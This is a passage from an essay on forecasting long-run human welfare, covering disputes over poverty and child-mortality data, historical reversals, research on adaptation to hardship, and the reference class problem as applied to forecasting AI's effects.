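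The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) points out that a commission led by the economist Tony Atkinson had advised the Bank not to change the poverty line until 2030. The complaint is fair if the aim is to measure progress against a fixed target. It matters less for the long-run trend, because poverty falls steeply with either line.

The share of people in extreme poverty has hardly changed since 2019, which matters more to a forecaster than the earlier decline. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued. These recent figures are partly estimates, because many poor countries have not run a survey for years.

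Part of the explanation is that the countries where poverty fell fastest have almost no extremely poor people left. Mahler (2026) finds in *Extreme Poverty* that between 1980 and 2019, at least 85 per cent of the world's poor lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the previous decade. More than half of the world's poor now live in countries where poverty has increased. If every country stays on its present path, the global poverty rate will rise from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2050.

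The world poverty rate could even rise while every country improved, because populations are growing fastest in the poorest countries. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each, and 2 per cent of people are poor in one and 40 per cent in the other. Their combined poverty rate is 21 per cent. A generation later the rates have fallen to 1 and 35 per cent, but the poorer country has grown to 200 million people, so the combined rate is nearly 24 per cent. A forecaster who extends only the world average would miss this effect.

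### The dispute over poverty before 1981

The World Bank's survey-based series on extreme poverty goes back only to 1981. In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a chart by Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, in which extreme poverty falls from 94 per cent of people in 1820 to 10 per cent in 2015. The anthropologist Jason Hickel replied in the Guardian that the early part of the chart was close to meaningless.

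The early figures came mainly from the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson. They took estimates of each country's average income, made assumptions about how evenly it was distributed, and calculated how many people fell below a fixed poverty line. Hickel objected that these estimates leave out much of what people lived on before they earned wages, such as common land, forests and shared grazing. If a colonial government takes a village's land and the villagers go to work in a mine, their recorded income can rise while they eat less.

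Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell replied that the historical estimates do include food that families grow for themselves. This answers the objection about farming, but historians find it much harder to value free firewood or a right to graze a cow. Losing these may well have hurt people without appearing in any estimate of national income.

The economic historian Michail Moatsos tried to improve on the fixed dollar line. For estimates that the OECD published in 2021, he calculated the cost in each country and year of the cheapest adequate diet plus minimal clothing, heating and housing, then counted the people who could not afford it. By this method, about 76 per cent of the world was extremely poor in 1820. The share fell below half only in 1956, then halved by 2001 and halved again by 2014. Moatsos dealt with the problem of prices, but for the nineteenth century he still needed estimates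 of income and inequality much like those Hickel had criticised.

In a 2023 paper, Dylan Sullivan and Hickel looked at wages, heights and death rates since the sixteenth century rather than national income. They found that an unskilled labourer in a city could usually earn enough to keep a family of four above bare subsistence, except during war, famine or dispossession. In their account, conditions got worse in many regions as European powers drew them into the world economy, and lasting improvement began only around the start of the twentieth century. They credit that improvement largely to anticolonial and socialist movements.

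City labourers are an imperfect guide to societies where most people farmed, and Sullivan and Hickel had to assume that a labourer could find work for about 250 days a year. Their evidence on heights does not depend on that assumption, but it has large gaps.

The methods give the most different results for China. By the World Bank's earlier line of $1.90 a day, nearly 90 per cent of Chinese people were extremely poor in 1981. Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel, using the cost of basic needs, estimate an average of under 6 per cent for the 1980s, because the state kept food and housing cheap. Their estimate rises to 68 per cent in the 1990s as market reforms pushed up prices.

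Life expectancy is a useful check on both claims. In 1981 it was more than ten years higher in China than in India, which would be surprising if nearly all Chinese people had lacked the basics. But it kept rising in China through the 1990s, which would be just as surprising if most of the population had suddenly lost the basics. So one method probably overstates deprivation in the 1980s, and the other in the 1990s.

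All sides agree that extreme poverty is far rarer now than in 1950, when, by Mahler's estimate, the rate was about 60 per cent. They disagree about how bad things were before that and when the improvement started. If Sullivan and Hickel are right, conditions in most of the world have been improving for about a century, and the causes include political movements that may not recur. Child mortality is better evidence than poverty for avoiding this dispute, because measuring it doesn't require estimating prices.

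### Two hundred years of one history

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but sustained improvement in living conditions began only about 200 years ago, which is less than 0.1% of that time.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen again. The rule adds one to the number of times it has happened, then divides the result by two more than the number of times it could have happened. There have been about eight generations since the 1820s. If living conditions improved in all eight, the rule gives a chance of 9 in 10 that they will improve in the next. But there have been about 12,000 generations since our species appeared. If only the last eight saw lasting improvement, applying the rule to all 12,000 gives a chance of less than 1 in 1,000.

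Neither answer is a serious forecast. They differ only because they use different reference classes. The recent generations are clearly the better class because earlier people had no vaccines, sewers or germ theory, but anyone who gives this reason has switched to the causes view.

Earlier runs of improvement ended. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the people of England in 1348 and 1349, and the survivors could ask for higher pay because there were fewer of them to work the same land. By the middle of the fifteenth century a labourer's wage bought far more than it had before the plague. Someone writing in 1450 could have pointed to a hundred years of progress. But as the population recovered, most of the gain disappeared by the early seventeenth century.

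Child mortality has fallen in every country in the world, but these declines are not independent evidence for the default view. People in Peru and Kenya live longer partly because they use the same vaccines and antibiotics, and a drug-resistant infection or a financial crisis can affect both countries.

If the fortunes of *n* countries have a correlation of *r* with one another (where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together), the countries' average is about as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent countries. With a correlation of 0.5, 190 countries are about as informative as two independent ones. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, they are about as informative as nine or ten.

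Comparing countries still helps to find causes. South Korea and North Korea began with the same language, climate and history, so the large gap in their living standards is good evidence that institutions matter. But comparing countries can't show what happens if the whole modern system fails, because there has only been one such system.

### Health after the adoption of farming

The adoption of farming, which began around 12,000 years ago, is the earlier change closest in size to the modern transformation. It allowed far more people to live on the same land and eventually made cities and writing possible. But many of the first farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them.

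Archaeologists can see signs of hunger and illness in bones and teeth. A child who goes hungry or falls seriously ill may stop growing for a time, which leaves lines in the tooth enamel, and long-term anaemia can leave small holes in the eye sockets. Both signs became more common in many places after people took up farming. Early farmers often ate a narrower diet, based on one or two cereals, and caught more infections because they lived close to their animals and their own waste.

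Short bones are weaker evidence by themselves, because the farmers who spread across Europe came from Anatolia and may simply have inherited a smaller build. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tested this in a 2022 *PNAS* paper, using 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both DNA and long-bone measurements. They estimated from the DNA how tall each person should have been and compared the estimate with the bones.

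Relative to the height their genes predicted, people of the Neolithic (the period of the first farmers) were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than those who lived before them. The gap gradually narrowed, and by the Iron Age, thousands of years after farming reached Europe, people were about 3.3 centimetres taller than the Neolithic group. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the initial drop shrank to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant. The result fits the older evidence from bones and teeth but would be weak evidence on its own.

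Some of that older evidence has another possible explanation. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues pointed out that an illness marks the bones only if the patient survives for a while, so a skeleton without marks may belong to someone who was healthy or to someone who died within days of falling ill. More marks could therefore mean that more people were surviving their illnesses. This objection is weaker against the evidence on height, since poor food and repeated infection stunt the children who survive.

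Farming also seems to have made little difference to child deaths. In Volk and Atkinson's figures, hunter-gatherers lost about the same share of their children, on average, as historical societies, most of which farmed. Farming populations grew mainly because women who stayed in one place could have children closer together.

Farming, one of the largest technological changes in history, supported many more people, but for millennia it did not give most of them healthier lives. A forecaster who counts farming as a success has to specify the date at which she is judging it, because the result in 5000 BCE was different from the result today.

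The usual series also cover only humans, but people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens, and most spend their short lives in crowded sheds. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters even a little could accept every figure in the table and still doubt that life on earth has improved overall.

### Reversals

Living conditions have also worsened many times since 1800, often within a year or two. Life expectancy in the United States fell from about 51 years to about 39 because of the 1918 influenza pandemic, but recovered almost at once. The two world wars had similar effects in the countries that fought them.

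The deadliest famine on record took place in China between 1959 and 1961, during the Great Leap Forward. The government had moved millions of farmers into steelmaking and construction, and officials reported huge harvests that did not exist. The state based its share of the grain on these false reports and kept exporting grain while villages starved. Estimates of the death toll range from 15 million to 55 million. The famine killed enough people to lower global life expectancy.

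In the UN's series, which starts in 1950, average world life expectancy has fallen sharply only one other time. COVID-19 lowered it from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, and by 2023 it had passed its earlier peak.

Slower reversals in single countries do not show up in the world average. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and took roughly twenty years to recover. In Zimbabwe, AIDS reduced life expectancy from about 60 in the mid-1980s to the mid-forties in the early 2000s. Zimbabweans born in 1960 saw health improve during their youth, and then many people their age died.

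The world has so far recovered from all of these reversals, usually within a few years. That is evidence of resilience, but a reversal can be called temporary only once it has ended, and a forecaster in Harare in 1995 could not tell from the trend how long the one under way would last.

### Child deaths after the 2025 aid cuts

A more recent reversal is still uncertain. In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, and Britain, Germany and France also cut their aid. That December the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, projected the first rise in child deaths this century, from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Child deaths under 5 believed to be rising for first time*, the projected death rate rose from about 36 to 37 per 1,000 births. Michigan Public (2025)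 reported that Brooke Nichols, a global health researcher at Boston University who was not involved in the work, thought the method looked sound.

Nobody has yet confirmed that child deaths rose in 2025. The latest UN estimates, released in March 2026 and presented in WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), end with 2024, before the aid cuts. In August 2026, Associated Press' *Aid cuts unravel lifelines for Nepali mothers and their children, in photos* (2026) still described a rise in 2025 as something people feared.

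These figures are easy to misread if sources are mixed. The UN estimates 4.9 million child deaths for 2024, 300,000 more than the IHME does. Comparing the UN's figure for 2024 with the IHME's projection for 2025 would show a misleading fall.

The UN's headline figures for deaths of children under five can also mislead when compared across years. UN statisticians revise the whole series in each round, and WHO warns against comparing one round with another. Arab News' *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026) gives the UN's reported figures as 4.9 million for 2022, 4.8 million for 2023 and 4.9 million for 2024. These figures seem to show a rise that began before the cuts, but they come from different rounds, and in the latest round deaths were still falling in 2024.

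The IHME's projection relies on the past relationship between health spending and child deaths. The Center for Global Development's *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (2025) similarly estimates that the fall in American spending may have caused between 500,000 and a million deaths, counting adults as well as children. A Lancet study cited by RTVE also projects more than 14 million deaths by 2030. These figures estimate the expected effect of lower spending, and nobody has counted the actual deaths.

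The Associated Press reports that newborn deaths in one Nepali village had fallen to zero before the United States cancelled a health programme, and that newborns were dying again within months. The timing is consistent with the cancellation having caused the deaths, but a village has so few births that two or three deaths could be chance.

A reliable count will take time because the countries where most children die have the poorest data. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) identifies 20 countries with very high child mortality that account for 44 per cent of the world's child deaths but only 11 per cent of the data points behind the estimates. Aid also pays for many of the surveys, so the aid cuts may make their own effects harder to measure. The Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* (2026) calls for representative data from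 the places in crisis.

Progress had already slowed before 2025. According to UNICEF, the child death rate fell by 3.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5 per cent a year since. Whatever the count for 2025 turns out to be, part of the earlier fall depended on money from a few rich governments, which were able to withdraw it within months.

### How long the improvement has lasted

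"Two centuries of progress" describes Sweden or Britain better than it describes the world. In India, life expectancy was still in the low twenties in the 1910s. Most people today live in countries where the improvement began no more than about a hundred years ago, and good worldwide measurements cover only about the last 75 years.

Within that period, the gains in survival are among the best-established facts in social science. They appear in registers, censuses and surveys that different people collected for different purposes, and they are far too large for data errors to explain. They also show how low child mortality can fall. In several countries only about 0.3 per cent of children now die before the age of 15, compared with nearly half in most earlier societies.

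This is a good basis for expecting child mortality to be somewhat lower in five or ten years, if health services keep working. Longer forecasts depend heavily on which period's trend the forecaster extends. If the death rate of 37 per 1,000 keeps falling at the pace of 2000 to 2015, it will be about 13 in 2050. At the pace since 2015, it will be about 25, and millions more children will have died by then. For extreme poverty, even the direction is in doubt, because the long decline stopped in 2019 and extending each country's current trend gives an increase.

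## What the evidence on adaptation to hardship shows

The trends in life expectancy and income do not show what happened to the people harmed by a particular change. Optimists usually answer that people and societies adapt, meaning they change in ways that reduce the lasting harm of a shock. Psychologists have tested this by following people through accidents and bereavements, and economists by studying the aftermath of layoffs and bombing raids. Archaeologists have tried something similar for prehistoric populations.

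### Happiness after a gain or a loss

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after a very good or very bad event. The best-known evidence for it is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the comparison group at 3.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke.

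The accident victims in this study had an average happiness rating of just under 3.0, well below the comparison group's, although people often retell the study as proof that even paralysis makes no lasting difference to happiness. The psychologists were surprised that the average was above the middle of the scale. The samples were tiny, the accidents had all happened within about the past year, and nobody had asked the participants beforehand how happy they were. The accident victims remembered their earlier lives as happier than the comparison group remembered theirs, which may be nostalgia.

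Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, avoid this last problem because they begin before the hardship occurs. In a 2004 paper, the psychologist Richard Lucas and his colleagues used a German panel of more than 24,000 people to study unemployment. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average it stayed below its earlier level even after they found new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to losing a job as people who had not.

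Lucas found even less adaptation to disability. In a 2007 paper he followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, along with 272 people in a British panel. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. A fall of one standard deviation takes someone from the middle of the population to about the bottom sixth. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*, which summarizes this research, reports that widows and widowers did better, recovering gradually over about seven years, though perhaps not completely.

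These results overturned the strong version of the theory, in which everyone always returns to a happiness "set point". *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* quotes Lucas's conclusion that "adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter".

Some apparent adaptation may also be recovery from the hardship itself. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to struggle with everyday activities such as washing or dressing. Wellbeing fell substantially on all three measures when the difficulty began. Kohler and Vanhoutte separated people whose difficulty lasted from those who regained the ability. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake someone who can dress herself again for someone who has adapted to needing help.

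### How common resilience is after trauma

Research on trauma is more hopeful. *Trajectories of resilience and dysfunction following potential trauma* (Galatzer-Levy, Huang and Bonanno, 2018) reviewed 54 studies of people who had lived through events such as war, serious injury or the death of a spouse. Each study had more than 100 participants and measured their psychological health at least three times. The review found four common patterns in psychological health over time.

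| Course | What happens to symptoms | Average share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | They stay low throughout | 65.7% |
| Recovery | They rise, then gradually fall | 20.8% |
| Chronic | They rise and stay high | 10.6% |
| Delayed onset | They become serious only after some time | 8.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because each average covers only the studies that found that course.

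About two thirds of people had few symptoms throughout, but this share varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Its standard deviation was 18 percentage points, so it would not be unusual for the share to be 50 per cent in one study and 80 per cent in another. Most of the studies covered single events, mainly accidents and other civilian traumas. When hardship was prolonged, the shares of people with chronic symptoms and of people who recovered from early symptoms were both larger.

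Researchers also disagree about how to sort people into these courses. They use a statistical program to group people whose symptom scores rise and fall in similar ways, but they have to decide how much members of the same group may differ. Many studies assumed that everyone in a group changed at the same rate and that scores were equally spread out in every group. In 2016 Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar reanalysed German panel data on unemployment, divorce and the death of a spouse without these assumptions, and the share of people who counted as resilient fell substantially. So the two-thirds figure depends partly on these assumptions. There is much stronger evidence that most people avoid lasting psychiatric illness after a single trauma.

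Knowing how people cope on average does not help much in predicting who will cope. In a review of disaster research, Bonanno et al. (2024) note that the traits and circumstances associated with resilience predict it surprisingly poorly, which they call the resilience paradox. A government may therefore correctly expect most people to cope with a shock without knowing who will need help.

### Getting used to a loss without making it good

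A person who loses a leg and sleeps soundly a year later counts as resilient in most of these studies, though she still has only one leg. People who argue that humanity always adapts often fail to distinguish getting used to a loss from repairing it.

The clearest evidence of the difference comes from workers who lose their jobs when a firm shrinks or closes. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* uses an American survey in which people describe how they felt during particular activities. In the first two years after losing a job, women reported more pain, sadness and stress than women who had not lost one, and the gap narrowed over time. Men also rated their lives lower overall after losing a job, and their ratings then recovered, but this pattern disappeared once the analysis adjusted for income, marriage and current employment.

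Pay recovers much less. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania workers who had been with their employers for at least six years before losing their jobs in the early 1980s. Comparison with similar workers who had stayed employed showed that, several years later, they were still earning about 25 per cent less than they would otherwise have earned. This is probably partly because much of a worker's experience is of little use in a different industry, as when a steelworker takes a job in a supermarket.

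The losses are larger when many people lose their jobs at once. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter calculated in 2011 that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost earnings equal to 1.4 years of their old pay if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. Sullivan and von Wachter found in 2009 that such workers' death rates were still 10 to 15 per cent higher than expected twenty years later.

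A survey of these workers' moods after five years could accurately find that they had adapted emotionally, even though their tax returns would show that their pay had not recovered. Optimists who promise that displaced workers will be fine usually mean that they will find work about as good as what they lost, and the evidence on pay contradicts that for many of these workers.

### Cities that came back and a country that did not

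Cities can recover even when many of their residents do not. In a 2002 paper, the economists Davis and Weinstein used the bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether a huge temporary shock permanently changes a city's size. American bombers attacked 66 cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and killing about 300,000 people. Most other cities had little damage. American planners spared Kyoto because they thought destroying such a historic city might strengthen Japanese resistance, and cities in the far north were mostly out of range.

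Davis and Weinstein compared the population growth of 303 cities between 1940 and 1947 with their growth afterwards. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. A coefficient of 0 would mean that bombed cities never made up any of the growth they had lost relative to other cities, and −1 that they made up all of it. The estimate for 1960 was −1.05. After adjusting for each city's prewar growth, it was −0.76, which means that cities had regained about three quarters of the loss. By 1965 this adjusted estimate was −1.03, a full recovery.

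Deaths averaged only about 1 per cent of residents in the cities with any casualties, so most of the missing people had fled and could return. Hiroshima is a harder test because the atomic bomb killed at least a fifth of its people, but it too returned to its pre-war growth path. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that the city's destroyed centre was the main business hub again within five years, and that the site's natural advantages do not explain why. People may have rebuilt where they expected others to rebuild, which would require them to remember where the centre was.

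The study measured cities' relative sizes, which can recover when newcomers replace the dead, so it provides little information about what happened to the families who were bombed. It also compares Japanese cities only with one another. If bombing had halved the population of every city, their relative sizes would not have changed, and the study would have found no damage.

Japan's cities also recovered during a long national boom. Government spending to rebuild particular cities accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the four worst-hit cities, which grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960. But Davis and Weinstein did not count food aid and industrial subsidies that went to the whole country, and the United States sent Japan roughly $2 billion in aid during the occupation. Steven Brakman and colleagues repeated the analysis for Germany in 2004 and found that bombed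 cities in West Germany tended to return to their former relative size, while those in East Germany did not. They thought the different postwar economic systems were the most likely reason.

The island of Ireland has never regained its 1841 population of about 8.2 million. From 1845, a potato disease destroyed much of the main food crop, and in the next few years about a million people died and at least another million emigrated. The population kept falling for decades, to about 4.4 million in 1911, and is about 7 million today.

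The bombing of Japan ended in August 1945, but the potato disease stayed in Ireland, and farmers had no effective spray against it for about forty years. Help also stopped too early. In July 1847 government soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day, but they were closed that autumn. Emigration continued long after the famine because people who had settled in America sent money home for their relatives' fares.

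Yet many of those who stayed in Ireland became better off. Labourers' wages rose over the following decades, partly because there were fewer labourers, and many emigrants earned far more abroad than they could have at home. Ireland eventually adapted if judged by income, but its population has still not recovered after 180 years, and neither measure takes account of the million people who died.

### Thirty thousand years of population downturns

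Ireland and Japan are only two cases, and a writer can pick whichever suits the argument. To avoid this, Riris, Silva and colleagues gathered archaeological evidence spanning 30,000 years from 16 regions for *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024). They used radiocarbon dates from old charcoal, bones and seeds. If archaeologists find many dated remains from one century and few from the next, the population probably shrank. The team fitted a growth curve to each region's dates and found 154 downturns, which they defined as periods when the evidence fell well below the curve.

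Recovery was slow. The median downturn lasted 98 years, so most people who were alive when one began did not live to see it end. It was also usually incomplete, because in 86 per cent of cases the estimated population was still lower at the end than at the beginning. To measure how far each population had come back, Riris and colleagues used the score

2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1,

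where *b* is the level at the start, *x* the lowest point and *e* the level at the end. A full recovery scores 1 and no recovery scores 0. The median was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining about 78 per cent of what had been lost. A population that fell from 100 to 60 would have climbed back to about 91.

Their main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. They suggest that survivors learned from each crisis and passed the knowledge on, but they call this speculation. Part of the link could come from how they measured frequency. They divided a downturn's position in its region's sequence by how long it lasted, so a short downturn counts as more frequent than a long one at the same position. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so higher frequency could go with shallower downturns even if nobody had learned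 anything.

The evidence is mixed on whether hardship prepares individuals for more of it. The unemployed Germans Lucas studied did not get used to losing jobs. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* summarises a study by Mark Seery and colleagues in which people who had been through some adversity reported higher wellbeing than people who had been through either none or a great deal.

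Riris and colleagues excluded regions whose populations never suffered a downturn. A bias in the other direction is harder to correct. A downturn normally ends when the evidence climbs back towards the growth curve, so a population has to recover at least partly for its downturn to end. The lessons that Riris and colleagues have in mind also come from survivors. If a small group starved on an island and left a few hearths, archaeologists may never find it, and the group did not pass on what it had learned.

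The Norse of Greenland left churches and were mentioned in Icelandic documents, which is unusual for a failed society. They arrived around 985 and numbered perhaps two or three thousand at their peak. When crops and livestock became unreliable, they ate more food from the sea. According to Riris and colleagues, this reduced the risk from a bad harvest but made them more vulnerable to the longer cooling of the North Atlantic. In 1350 they might have seemed well adapted, but by the later fifteenth century they were gone. Their last written record describes a wedding in 1408. The Inuit, who had better equipment for hunting seals through the ice, survived in Greenland.

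Not every abandoned settlement shows a failure to cope with the climate. Nobody knows how many of the Greenland Norse died there and how many sailed away. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, warn against blaming climate for a social change just because the two happened at about the same time. They studied a remote upland site in the north of Ireland, using volcanic ash of known age to date its soil layers precisely. People kept using this poor land through the climate swings of the last thousand years. Places like this rarely become famous because communities that disappear make more memorable stories.

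### Heat deaths and the changing climate

Americans' adaptation to heat is one of the best-documented successes. *Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016) matched monthly death records for every state with daily temperatures from 1900 to 2004. It compared, for example, an unusually hot July in Illinois with other Julys in Illinois, so that permanent differences between states would not distort the result. Over the century, the effect on deaths of a day averaging more than 80°F (about 27°C) fell by 75 per cent, with almost all of the decline after 1960. If hot days had stayed as deadly as before 1960, about 20,000 more Americans would have died each year.

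The researchers tested three explanations for the decline in heat deaths. Deaths fell more in states where more homes got air conditioning, but not in states where more homes got electricity or where there were more doctors per person. Air conditioning accounted for essentially the whole decline. It was not assigned at random, so something else that spread along with it could have saved those lives. But it made no difference on cooler days or to deaths in car accidents, and it protected people over 65 more than younger people, as one would expect if cooling itself were responsible.

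*Heat-related mortality and adaptation to heat in the United States* confirms that heat became less deadly. In the cities studied, each 10°F rise in a day's temperature accounted for 51 of every 1,000 deaths in 1987 and 19 in 2005. The reason is less clear, because the study did not find statistically significant evidence that air conditioning explained the difference between cities. Many homes already had air conditioning by 1987, so later improvements may have had other causes.

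People have adapted much less to the climate as a whole. In *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*, Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same change in weather does less damage now than it did up to half a century ago. They examined 21 outcomes, including deaths, crop yields, crime and storm damage. Six had become less sensitive to the climate, five had become more sensitive, and the other ten showed no statistically significant change. The researchers caution that some measures may still have worked in some places.

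Patrick Brown objects that crop yields rose and deaths from famine and natural disasters fell during decades of warming. This can be true even if farmers are no better protected against heat. Suppose a field produced 2 tonnes of maize in 1970, and a hot summer reduced the harvest by 10 per cent. The same field now produces 4 tonnes, and a hot summer still reduces the harvest by 10 per cent. The farmer has twice as much food, as Brown would emphasise, but she now loses 0.4 tonnes in a hot summer instead of 0.2. A post on a World Bank blog makes the same distinction about air conditioning in schools. Adaptation means that heat lowers test scores by less than before, so higher scores in cooled classrooms are not enough to show it. The post adds that people may adapt to the hottest days but not to average ones, which a study of averages would miss.

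*Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, a post about a newer working paper, argues in reply to Burke and colleagues that economic development drives much of the adaptation that does occur. This fits the American case, since a family needs money and a reliable power supply to run an air conditioner. Poorer countries therefore cannot count on the same result. Air conditioning also adds to climate change because, as Barreca and colleagues point out, the power stations that supply it often burn fossil fuels.

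### The conditions for recovery and how technology could remove them

Several conditions recur in cases where people or places recovered well. Forecasters can check for each of them in a new case, but only as a rough guide, because nobody has tested them together on a large set of cases.

Bombing destroyed two thirds of the productive capacity of the Japanese cities it hit, but most of their engineers and carpenters survived and rebuilt with skills they already had. Automation instead leaves the workplace standing but makes workers' skills less valuable, which is roughly what happened to Pennsylvania's steelworkers. Over a longer period, the skills could disappear. If AI systems did all the work that junior engineers now learn from, there might be few experienced engineers left in thirty years to take over if the systems failed.

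Most people who recovered also had somewhere unharmed to turn to. About 80 per cent of the cities Davis and Weinstein studied were virtually untouched by bombing, and refugees could wait in the countryside. Starving Irish families could sail to America, where wages were higher. More widespread damage leaves fewer such places, and Davis and von Wachter found that losing a job cost men twice as much when unemployment was high. A technology that spread through most countries and occupations within a few years could put far more workers in that position at once, while leaving governments with less income tax revenue to help them.

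Even in the good cases, widows and widowers took about seven years to recover, and bombed cities took fifteen to twenty. Retraining is faster, but if a translator spends two years learning to be a bookkeeper and AI systems take over bookkeeping in the meantime, the training won't help her find work as one. If that happens repeatedly, Lucas's results give no reason to expect later shocks to hurt less than the first.

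The recoveries from bombing also began only after the bombing had stopped. An invention seldom goes away, so permanent technological change is more like a disability or the Irish potato disease. The fall in heat deaths is the best evidence that people can adapt to a lasting hardship, because they became much safer even though summers did not get cooler. However, they knew the danger well, and by 1956 some 99 per cent of American homes had the electricity that an air conditioner needs. Each family could also buy its own protection. A worker cannot buy anything that restores demand for her skills, so she depends on employers to create new work or on a government to replace part of her income, and the Irish soup kitchens show that a government can provide effective help and then stop.

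## Which past cases are comparable

Japan's bombed cities regained their populations but Ireland did not, so a forecast of how people will adapt to AI depends on which of these cases AI resembles. Every use of a base rate requires choosing which cases to compare. Philosophers have looked for a rule for making this choice since the nineteenth century but have not found one that always works.

### The reference class problem

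The logician John Venn gave a hypothetical example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, and his doctor has to decide whether to send him there. Both statistics can be true, but they lead to opposite advice. Smith also belongs to a class for every other property he has, and each class may have its own base rate.

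In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The doctor should therefore look for records of English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. This is good advice if such records exist. If they don't, she has only the two original classes, and Reichenbach's rule can't choose between them because neither contains the other. She also can't keep narrowing the class indefinitely, because a class of people who matched Smith in every respect would contain only him.

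Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use a rodeo to show how much a probability can depend on the comparison group. Only ten of the thousand people at the rodeo paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent if we go by everyone at the rodeo, 33 per cent if we go by the Canadians and 10 per cent if we go by the Scouts.

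The details of a case can sometimes settle a question that the choice of reference class leaves open. In this example, no base rate settles whether Alfred paid, but the numbers show that he did. If he hadn't, nine other Scouts and two other Canadians must have, which makes eleven people when only ten paid. If twenty people had paid, the question would still be open.

People used to treat the reference class problem as a problem for anyone who defines probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the other main definitions have their own versions of it. For example, someone who treats the probability of an outcome from AI as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about AI should affect that belief, and by how much.

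### Why the outside view works for roads

The outside view nevertheless works well in some fields. Kahneman and Tversky recommended it in 1979 to correct over-optimistic plans, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes how the British government came to use it for transport. A planner first finds a class of similar finished projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. She then works out how often those projects overran and by how much, and places her own project in that distribution.

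The reference class for roads contained 172 projects. Four fifths of them overran their budgets by 32 per cent or less, so a planner who will accept a one in five risk of running out of money should add 32 per cent to her estimate. If she will accept only a one in ten risk, she should add 45 per cent. Railways overrun by more, so the corresponding additions are 57 and 68 per cent.

The engineering firm Ove Arup was the first to apply these figures, in a 2004 review of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. Ove Arup calculated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80 per cent chance of being enough. Edinburgh eventually built parts of two planned lines as one, which opened in 2014, well short of its intended end. It cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million.

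Road and rail projects suit this method because there are many of them, they go wrong in similar ways, and somebody records what each one cost. The causes of their cost overruns also persist. Planners are too optimistic, and cities that compete for government money have a reason to make their projects look cheap. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts had not become more accurate over seventy years. Someone who holds the causes view could readily accept a forecast based on these projects.

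The number of forecasts matters as well as the number of past cases. Roth and Tolbert point out that when two forecasters use different classes of past cases, and so disagree about thousands of predictions, they can check the outcomes. At least one will have been wrong on average and can correct her method. This can happen within months in a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted. It can't happen with a single forecast, and we can observe at most one civilization developing advanced AI.

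Flyvbjerg himself warns that the outside view may miss outcomes that lie "outside all historical precedents", and that the right reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. He thinks these warnings matter little for most construction, because a city that has never built a metro can still learn from cities that have.

### Five classes for advanced AI

People who forecast the effects of AI have proposed classes that differ both in size and in what they suggest.

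| Class | Number of past cases | What the class suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | Thousands or more, depending on how someone counts | It will do more good than harm |
| General-purpose technologies | About two dozen | It will bring large gains, but slowly and at some workers' expense |
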